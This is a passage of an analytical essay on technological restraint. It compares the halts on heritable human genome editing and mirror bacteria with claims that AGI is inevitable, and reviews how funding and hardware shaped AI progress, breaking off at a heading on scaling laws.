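In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui told an international summit on genome editing that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to make the girls, known as Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV, as Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. A third child was born some months later. Nobody knew enough about the method to say whether it was safe. The children did not have HIV, and the editing might have caused other mutations that they could pass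 on.

Scientists already had a strong taboo against heritable genome editing, and it failed the first time someone was determined to break it. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, which only a state can build, an edited embryo requires just a small team and a fertility clinic, so persuading nearly everyone in the field to hold back was not enough.

The taboo did affect what happened next. Other scientists condemned He's work instead of racing to repeat it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019, and the government changed the law. He has since been released and has returned to gene-editing research without the government's support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by Greely. Greely suggested in 2020 that the sentence might frighten some imitators and make others more careful about where they worked.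 Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment.

National rules on heritable genome editing are stricter than the history of the cloning treaty might suggest. *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found relevant policies in 96 countries, and none of them permits anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Researchers from Dalhousie University and the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group that opposes heritable editing, wrote the paper.

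### The ten-year moratorium

Scientists who want to stop a line of work have few legal powers, so they often call for a moratorium, a pause that lasts for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The best-known example dates from 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, and most of the work went ahead.

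Some researchers asked for a voluntary moratorium on heritable editing in 2015, and He's experiment led to new calls for one in 2019. In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, as Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* reported. They were the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society for Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which includes companies. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes heritable editing as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use.

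They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies that wanted to make heritable editing normal. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that editing should proceed because "the technology is ready". The societies' first reply is that nobody has shown that it is ready, at least not without harmful effects. This is a good answer for now, but it doesn't address whether readiness would justify editing, and it will weaken if the technique improves.

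Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, make a fuller case for waiting at least ten years. They argue that there is no medical need, that safety is unproven, and that nobody has settled the ethical and political questions, such as whether editing would lead to eugenics or widen inequality. Research could answer the safety objection, but the ethical and political questions would remain even if the method were perfect.

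The medical argument for heritable genome editing depends on whether embryo screening can already prevent the disease. If one parent carries a single copy of a mutation that causes disease, about half of the couple's embryos should be free of it. A fertility clinic can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one without editing. This works for most couples at risk, but some get no healthy embryos by chance, and a few can't produce any.

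One advantage of a moratorium is that people can support it for different reasons. Someone who thinks heritable editing is always wrong can sign alongside someone who only thinks it is too early. Their disagreement becomes a problem near the end, when they have to say what would satisfy them. An end date also lets investors plan, since a company founded in 2025 could spend the ten-year moratorium getting ready.

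Most members of the three organisations calling for a moratorium work on gene therapies for patients who have already been born, and the changes these therapies make are not inherited. A moratorium on heritable editing would barely affect their work, whereas a scandal over edited babies could damage their field. This interest doesn't make their reasons bad, but supporting a moratorium is not a great sacrifice for them.

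### The companies

Some people did not want to wait, and in June 2025 about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents met in Berkeley to discuss the future of human reproduction. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes open interest in making children smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded a company that tests embryos, told attendees that historians would highlight the meeting as part of the moment when humans took control of their own evolution.

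Three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were then considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, compared her project's importance to that of the atomic bomb and named the company after the Manhattan Project. The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics.

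*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports on NPR's visit to Origin's laboratory in New York that September. The company takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests whether its editing tools can correct the mutations in them. The work is at a very early stage. Using an edited embryo to make a baby is illegal in the United States, where Congress has long barred the FDA from considering such experiments. Tie hopes to collect enough data to change lawmakers' minds, there and abroad.

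So in late 2026 a company is allowed to edit human embryos in an American laboratory, raise money for the work and talk about its hopes for edited babies, but it is not allowed to try to produce one. Newer editing methods are more accurate than the one He Jiankui used, though most scientists still think it is too early to use them for a pregnancy, and some think that may never be safe.

Tie told NPR that if a technology can be proven safe and can help hundreds of millions of people, "it is unethical to not pursue this research". This is a better argument than the one the societies rejected, because it rests on the benefit to patients and not on readiness alone. But hundreds of millions is roughly the number of people with inherited diseases, and far fewer couples need editing because screening has failed them. Proving safety would also eventually require doctors to follow edited children,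 and probably their children, for decades. Tests on cells can rule out some dangers before then, but not others.

Still, some families want embryo editing. Nicole Ezra, a New York therapist, has an inherited condition that fills the digestive system with growths that can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband, Asaf, got an embryo without the mutation, but they lost the pregnancy. They have since given Origin three embryos with the mutation for its research and invested in the company. People like them would have to wait during a moratorium, and a woman of 38 may not be able to wait ten years to have a child.

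Several critics doubt that preventing disease is the new companies' main aim. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that they are in the business of "baby improvement". Tie denies that Origin has any such interest. The critics have some economic grounds for suspicion, because couples whom screening can't help are a small market, while parents who would like a taller or cleverer child might be a very large one.

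Another critic, the London biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, fears the companies may rush, make a mistake and set back work that could one day help families. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, expects clinics to open in countries with looser rules. The clinics would need a government that tolerates them and enough customers who can pay to travel, but no new scientific discovery.

### Mirror bacteria

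Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. No such organism exists, and nobody can yet make one.

Chemists have worked with individual mirror molecules for decades. The body breaks down these molecules slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them, so they could be useful as long-lasting drugs. Some biologists saw a whole mirror cell as a natural and exciting next goal.

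In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a 299-page technical report. The 38 signers included the genome scientists Craig Venter and George Church and specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Two were Nobel laureates and 16 belonged to national academies. Two of the signers later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were now warning against. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that these scientists' own analysis had changed their minds.

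Living things recognise each other's molecules by shape, so the signers worried that immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, as might the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If it escaped, it could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and it might be impossible to remove from the environment. It would have some handicaps, including fewer usable nutrients, but the signers judged that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive.

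All of this is inferred from experiments on mirror molecules and from general biology, because nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, British government advisers have pointed out that the reversed structure could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect normal cells. The signers responded to the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the builders, saying that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence appears that they would be safe. Their position sets a condition, as a moratorium does, but no date.

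The group estimated that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years, given large investments and several technical advances. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, written when the warning came out, called the threat "distant, and avoidable", but avoidable only if people knew about it. The signers made their forecast to prevent it from coming true, the opposite of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Publicity may also attract someone who wants to do harm. The signers evidently thought that well-meaning researchers were more likely to build a mirror bacterium, and that most of them would stop if they understood the danger.

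The response has grown since then. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the question. According to kz24.news, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences, and in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone, anywhere, from creating it. Specialists in synthetic biology, biosafety and regulation met in Singapore on September 28. *The Economist* has urged countries to agree not to fund such organisms, to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components and to limit the help that AI systems can give. Most of this is still advice. Funders are probably best placed to act on it, because the work would be long and expensive, and they can refuse a grant without waiting for a law.

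Few scientists defend building the bacterium. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the signers, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). They disagree about how much else to restrict. According to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, some worried scientists want to ban the research or restrict it heavily, while others fear losing useful chemistry. CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, held a biosafety workshop that included a session for "alternative perspectives" and addressed how rules could keep pace with the science "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work". Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) responded to the workshop in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*.

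The objection is stronger against rules that would restrict even single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may become medicines, than against limits on the later steps. Better tools for making large mirror molecules would help drug researchers but also bring a living mirror cell closer. Oppenheimer's committee had the same difficulty in 1949, when it wanted to develop boosters but renounce the Super.

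### What each group gave up

The three cases differ most in how much anyone had to sacrifice.

| | Human cloning | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The science when resistance began | Worked in a sheep, once in 277 attempts | Used on three children | At least ten years from possible |
| Who held back | Governments and nearly all capable researchers | Governments, scientific societies and most researchers | Leading researchers in the field |
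| What they gave up | Very little | Very little, though some families lose a hope of healthy children | For some, a long-standing research goal |
| Who is pushing the other way | Hardly anyone | Several companies with investors | No known project, but related research continues |
| How long it has lasted by December 2026 | Almost 30 years since Dolly, 13 since the first cloned human embryos | 8 years since He's announcement | 2 years |

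The mirror-life researchers probably made the largest voluntary sacrifice, since some of them gave up work they had wanted to do. They did so early, before there were companies, customers or large teams whose jobs depended on the research. The decision would have been harder years later, with a mirror cell partly built.

Most of the people who called for a halt to heritable editing are not the ones a halt would harm. The halt may still be the right policy, since most safety rules disadvantage someone, but this mismatch makes it less stable. Families with sick children make sympathetic witnesses before a legislature, and they now have companies to help them.

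### Whether a few decades prove anything

Barnett and colleagues object that human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, too short a time to tell us much. Researchers had no cloned human embryo until 2013, so the period in which someone with the right skills could have tried is even shorter, closer to 13 years.

Suppose that the chance of somebody producing a cloned baby is the same every year, and that we would hear about the birth. If the chance were 20% a year, the probability of 13 years without a cloned baby would be 0.8^13, or about 5%. At 10% a year it would be 25%, and at 5% a year 51%. The record so far is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong push towards cloning, but it can't rule out a weak one. A chance of 5% a year would still make a cloned baby 92% likely within the next fifty years.

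So the objection is right about "never". But in 2007 Tobin said that someone would probably clone a person soon, not just by the end of the century, and he was wrong.

Human cloning looks more like an abandoned technology than a delayed one, because the people who hoped to develop it gradually stopped trying even as the science improved. Heritable genome editing looks more like a delay. Several groups want to develop it, they have money, and the tools get better every year. If one of them succeeds in 2040, the eight years so far will have been part of that delay.

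Even then, the pause would have done some good. Children born from edited embryos in 2040 would face lower risks than Lulu and Nana did, because researchers have used the time to develop more accurate methods, and their parents would know more about what they were agreeing to.

Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years, so its absence is not evidence of restraint. Restraint can be tested only once a laboratory is able to build one.

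## Claims that advanced AI is bound to be built

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria thought people could avoid building them, but many people who work on AI say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are bound to be built. AGI would match human ability across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at them. Nobody has built either yet, so these claims are forecasts. Some appeal to how science and technology develop, which makes them arguments from scientific momentum. Others appeal to what companies and countries stand to gain.

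### Laws of progress

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and expected the curve of progress to become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces similar forecasts from Adams to the leaders of today's AI companies. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity", a point at which technology would transform human life beyond recognition. Vinge was more certain that it would happen than how it would happen, and he thought the technical details were unimportant.

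The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the best-known version of this claim. He accepts that each technology's growth follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then levelling off as the technology reaches its limits. But he argues that each technology helps people build the next one, whose curve is steeper, so the whole series grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to microchips, and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

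This is close to a pure argument from momentum, because progress causes more progress and nobody has to want the result. Its main weakness is that early growth doesn't reveal where growth will stop. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that many of Kurzweil's exponential curves are really the lower parts of S-curves. The usual formula for an S-curve is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

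where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Well before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher, a gap that noisy data can easily hide. At the halfway point the exponential is twice as high.

Ceilings are hard to predict too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but the American figure has since passed 90%.

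Fisher and Severini also cite a 2020 study in which economists found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, was halving about every 13 years. If that is right, people have to double their research effort every 13 years, or raise it by about 5.5% a year, to keep progress steady. Kurzweil could answer that AI will increasingly do the research. Research would then need fewer scientists, but somebody would still have to pay for the computers. Past growth curves reflect the budgets that people approved, so extending a curve assumes that people will keep approving them.

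Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, appeals to physics instead. Its adherents claim that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable and that "technocapital" is the engine, according to Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter. Under the second law, the entropy, roughly the disorder, of an isolated system does not decrease. The law holds whether or not anyone builds AGI, just as it held when Congress cancelled the supersonic airliner. An accelerationist might reply that societies that use more energy tend to outgrow others. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition, and thermodynamics gives it no further support.

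### Altman and Hinton on Oppenheimer

In the summer of 2019, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the reporter Cade Metz, "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz reported the remark in a *New York Times* profile, reprinted by the NZ Herald (2023), and wrote that Altman was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer.

The paraphrase is a stronger claim than Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems, because it leaves out the scientists and implies that a technology will be built simply because it is possible. Taken literally, it is the second premise of the argument from momentum, and the history of human cloning counts against it.

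Altman's own conduct didn't suggest that a technology gets built just because it is possible. Earlier in the meal, he had shown Metz a contract on his phone that he had spent months negotiating, under which Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to the profile, OpenAI's contracts with investors also let its board shut the technology down at any time. Altman could consistently believe that someone would build AGI anyway and that his negotiations would help decide who. But AGI would then be built because several groups wanted to build it and could raise the money.

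Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI when the *New York Times* published an interview with him on May 1, 2023. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The newspaper also reported that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technical sweetness, but that he no longer did so.

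Hinton's two explanations are independent. A researcher can find a problem sweet when no rival is working on it, and the replacement argument, that someone else would have done the work anyway, applies equally to a problem that nobody enjoys. Hinton called that argument an excuse, which suggests that he did not think it justified much.

Altman put the case at more length in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. It presents history as a series of ages, from stone to farming to industry, with an age of intelligence next. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, objects that this makes a set of recent investment decisions look like the next stage of history. Altman sums up the research behind modern AI as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the rival approaches and the people who funded the work. Yet he also wrote that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and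 human will". People could withhold any of these, so the essay is less deterministic than its account of history suggests.

### The Mechanize essay

The fullest case for inevitability is the October 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They begin with a choice that AI developers seem to face, between tools that help people to work and agents that replace them. They think this choice is an illusion, because someone will build the agents anyway. The argument has four steps:

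1. Technologies form a tree, in which each depends on earlier ones, and people discover this tree instead of designing it.
2. Societies cannot refuse a technology that offers large advantages and has no substitute.
3. AI that fully automates human work is such a technology.
4. Full automation is also desirable, so we should hasten it.

Nobody could have invented the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence leaves little room for choice, citing inventions made more than once and societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax collectors.

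Drago replies with examples of technologies that people lost or never developed. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the sky, and more than a thousand years passed before anyone made a machine of similar complexity. Builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own. These examples fit a tree that limits what people can build next, but are hard to reconcile with one that determines what people will build and when.

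Barnett and colleagues also apply the idea to AI. They use the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But Nvidia's revenue is what customers paid for chips, so the computing power was available because people had already decided to buy it.

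**Technologies without substitutes.** Barnett and colleagues admit that countries have held back nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also cite other failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot do without it altogether.

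In all of these cases somebody had already built the technology, and copying a design or software is usually much easier than creating the original. The examples are therefore good evidence that governments struggle to contain a working technology, but weaker evidence about whether they could have prevented it. Nuclear weapons don't fully fit the pattern, because only nine countries have them although several others could have built them.

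Drago points out that the essay's claim narrows. At first the claim is that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once their prerequisites exist. Later it is that only those offering a decisive advantage are sure to arrive. The narrower claim is more plausible, and it fits the supersonic airliner and human cloning, which offered little advantage to anyone. But under this claim, scientific readiness only makes a technology possible, and people build it because they want profit or fear a rival.

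Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate the step to full automation. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to almost every job, and that any country that refused AI would quickly fall far behind.

Whether "more competitive" means "inevitable" depends on what governments do. A country that gives up automated labour falls behind only if its rivals don't give it up too. Barnett and colleagues could reply that an agreement to give it up wouldn't last, because each country would gain so much by breaking it. That may be right, but it is a forecast about diplomacy that the state of the science can't settle.

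Drago also doubts that AI that replaces workers will always outcompete AI that helps them. People who want help with their work far outnumber companies that want to automate jobs. Having more customers would give the makers of assistive tools more feedback and lower their costs, as happened with solar panels. Part of this argument relied on the poor performance of autonomous agents in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. Both sides have a commercial interest. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI for individual users, and the Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs.

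Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is good as well as inevitable, and they do not treat the second claim as proof of the first. Their separate reasons include material abundance, longer lives and an end to chronic pain, but they cover these in only a few short paragraphs. Drago quotes a much gloomier essay that Barnett published earlier in 2025. In it, Barnett guessed that there was a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

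Low wages need not mean poverty, since people could live on investments or government payments, and Mechanize has argued that they would. Drago thinks it unwise to rely on the generosity of whoever holds the wealth. Barnett had also written that AGI might be bad for people if they lost their property through expropriation or revolution. Whether full automation is desirable therefore depends heavily on laws and politics, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening claim that technology will develop in roughly the same way "regardless of what choices we make now".

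### What is supposed to do the pushing

The claims differ in what they say would bring advanced AI about:

| Claim | What brings the technology about |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns | Earlier progress |
| Altman's remark in 2019 | Possibility alone |
| Effective accelerationism | Physics and investment |
| *The Intelligence Age* | Accumulated discoveries, computing power, energy and human will |
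| Hinton's "normal excuse" | Other researchers |
| Vinge's later theory | Accelerating progress, AI that improves itself, and competition |
| Barnett and colleagues | Technical prerequisites, then profit and rivalry |

In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge added competition to his theory. He argued that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first.

The claims that rely on science alone are the weakest. Altman's remark has clear counterexamples, and Kurzweil's law depends on extending a curve. Vinge's later theory and the Mechanize essay are much harder to dismiss, because the incentives they describe are real and large. Both predict that people will build AGI because they want its benefits or fear who might get it first, which is an argument from incentives rather than scientific momentum. The same science would have a different result if governments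 changed what people could gain from it.

### Replies, and answers to them

Lovely argued in *The Guardian* in July 2025 that AGI is not inevitable. Lovely says that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. Keep the Future Human, an essay that proposes global limits on AI's general capability, calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

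A determinist can accept that people choose every technology and still predict what they will choose. Customers choose freely whether to buy umbrellas, but a shopkeeper can be quite sure they will buy more when it rains. To answer the Mechanize essay, critics have to show that the people who could stop AGI might realistically want to, and that enough of them could act together.

Drago's more serious objection is that the thesis is unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that a technology's advantage must have been decisive if the technology arrives, and small if it doesn't. They can avoid this circular reasoning by judging the advantage beforehand. Barnett and colleagues partly do so for human cloning, which they say would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. Anyone could have made that judgment when Dolly was born, because a clone grows up no faster than another child.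 They have also committed themselves in advance on AI, but they give no date by which we could call them wrong.

Drago also finds it odd to recruit for a cause that is bound to win. He compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues have a good answer, since they write that people can hasten full automation even if they cannot prevent it. If automation brings cures for fatal diseases, having them even a year earlier would help people who would otherwise die waiting.

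This answer, however, removes "only delay" as a reason to dismiss what critics propose. If a small company can bring the date forward, other people can push it back, and they may have good reasons to. The extra years could go into safety research, new laws or negotiations between rivals. Herbert York thought that restraint over the hydrogen bomb might have gained three years.

Other critics of the essay argue that a few decisive events shape history, and that nobody can predict them from general trends. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, a nuclear war might have followed.

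Petrov's decision is strong evidence against the claim that the future of civilization is already fixed, but weaker evidence about AGI, because it did not affect whether nuclear missiles existed. Barnett and colleagues could reply that somebody will build AGI as long as civilization survives. The critics' comparison of printing in China and Europe bears more directly on technology. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but casting thousands of characters was difficult, and the invention changed much less in China than in Europe. This suggests that an invention's effects may be uncertain even if the invention itself is certain to appear.

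Some people accept much of determinism and think it should alarm us. They think the way a society produces things strongly affects how its rulers treat people. Governments today need healthy, educated workers, which gives them a reason to look after their citizens. If machines did nearly all the work, that reason would mostly disappear. A determinist who thinks this way has no grounds for assuming that full automation will turn out well, and has good reason to care about how it happens. Britain would probably have lost its empire sooner or later, for example, but Canada's path to independence was slow and orderly, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

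This is probably the best use of determinism in the debate, because it gives due weight to the economic pressures without excusing anyone who adds to them.

### Studies of inevitability as a way of talking

Several researchers have studied what people assume when they call AI inevitable and how the word affects debate. They mostly use close reading, so they can show how an argument is built but not how many people it persuades.

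Fisher and Severini compare the writings of "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with those of sceptics. "Strong" transformationalists such as Kurzweil treat the change as certain, while "weak" ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom treat it as likely. Fisher and Severini argue that any forecast has to assume answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether people can build a non-biological intelligence and recognise it if they do, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

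Fisher and Severini may overstate how hard it is to settle the first question with evidence. A machine that can do people's jobs will affect society whether or not philosophers agree to call it intelligent, and people can test what it does. But they make a useful point about expert opinion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's kind of argument and relied on surveys of experts. In one survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the surveyors had organised. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to attend and answer, so the estimates may partly reflect the assumptions Bostrom wanted to avoid.

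Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that belief in AGI's inevitability reinforces itself. Companies and governments that think AGI is certain have a strong reason to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They do not measure this effect, but fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect in 1939.

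Barkett compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 10,000 words that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in October 2024. Barkett finds that the two essays differ in style but share the same habits. Each author plays down his role as a prophet before making prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in a long story, and mentions risks that do not change his conclusion. Each also describes a future that seems to need companies like his. Barkett concludes that the firms are drawn to this language by their position at the front of the field, and not just by their leaders' personalities.

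Two essays are limited evidence for that conclusion, and Barkett grants that imitation and shared commercial interests may explain part of the likeness. The evidence that Altman sees AI as inevitable is also stronger than the evidence that Amodei does. In the passage that Barkett relies on most, Amodei says that humanity was already heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", towards democracy and the rule of law. He is describing where AI might help take us, and does not say that somebody was bound to build it.

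Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find determinism among critics of AI as well. They analyse one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms such as bias and exploitation. They read each text as treating the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But a future that depends on what people adopt is not inevitable, and MIRI's remedy, an international "off switch" for AI development, would be pointless if someone would build superintelligence whatever anyone decided.

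*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this language reaches people with power. Leach studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified for about 15 hours. She sorted short passages of the transcripts by theme, and one of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", since anyone could get the published algorithms and send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker also said that nobody could put the genie back.

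Dally was right that nobody can recall published algorithms. But his point hardly applies to more powerful systems that no one has built yet, which were what worried people who wanted a pause. Two of the witnesses, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said at one hearing that he did not think a pause would happen. He compared the situation to a gold rush, with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law.

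Leach thinks that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI down. She can't establish this by choosing representative quotations, because they don't show what he would have supported without that belief. He may simply have judged, correctly, that his colleagues would not vote for a pause. The hearings were also about how to regulate AI, so the senators clearly thought they could do something. Still, the reason Blumenthal gave was a lack of rules and enforcement, which Congress could have supplied.

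## What has driven AI progress: science, money and demand

AI research has stalled more than once when its sponsors lost patience, and its fastest years have coincided with enormous spending. If scientific momentum alone had driven the field, progress should have been fairly steady, whatever sponsors thought of it.

### Two funding cuts

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, who did not work on computers, whether AI deserved its grants. In his 1973 report, he was fairly content with research on practical automation and with computer models of the brain, but thought that attempts to connect the two, mainly through general-purpose robots, had failed. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at each step and tries every sequence must check a million sequences for a six-step plan and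 a trillion for a twelve-step plan. A method that solves toy puzzles can therefore be useless for real problems. The Council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities.

A believer in scientific momentum can fairly argue that funding fell because the science had stalled, but it recovered for a different reason. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and the next year Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey computing programme.

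The United States also responded to Japan. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It was supposed to produce a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. In a later history of the programme, Philip Shiman and Alex Roland, the historian who compares technology to an open door, describe planners who expected progress in chips, software and AI to connect and speed each other up. This mostly didn't happen. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding sharply, and the initiative ended in 1993. It helped to develop parallel computers but did not produce machine intelligence.

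In the 1980s, a rich sponsor that feared a rival could not buy the technology, because nobody knew how to make it. This is the best evidence in AI's history that the science matters independently of the money.

Some research continued without much money or demand. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections, when most of the field had lost interest. From 2004 a small Canadian research programme helped support them. The researchers worked on the problem largely for its own sake, as scientific momentum would lead us to expect, but they progressed slowly until they got better computers.

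### The hardware lottery

Those computers came from the video game industry. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the case in a 2020 essay to illustrate the "hardware lottery", her term for a research idea winning because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Training and running neural networks takes a very large number of simple multiplications, many of which a computer can do at the same time. Graphics chips can do thousands of calculations at once, while ordinary processors do only a few, because games need the colour of every point on the screen to be calculated. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training neural networks by the late 1980s, but had no cheap way to run them on a large scale. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned, among other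 things, to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did a similar job with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

Also in 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics chips sold to gamers. A Swiss group had already won smaller contests with the same combination of methods and chips. This looks like a multiple discovery, which suggests that once the chips were good enough, someone was likely to use them this way. But the chips had been designed for games and paid for by gamers. Without that demand, chipmakers might have improved hardware that suited a different approach, and progress in neural networks might have come years later.

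Hooker worried that the hardware lottery had become harder to escape. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, so an idea that needs a different kind of hardware starts at a greater disadvantage than neural networks did. This is an example of Hughes's technological momentum, in which past investment makes one path cheaper than others. The next step in AI may seem natural partly because it suits existing chips.

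### What a scaling law predicts

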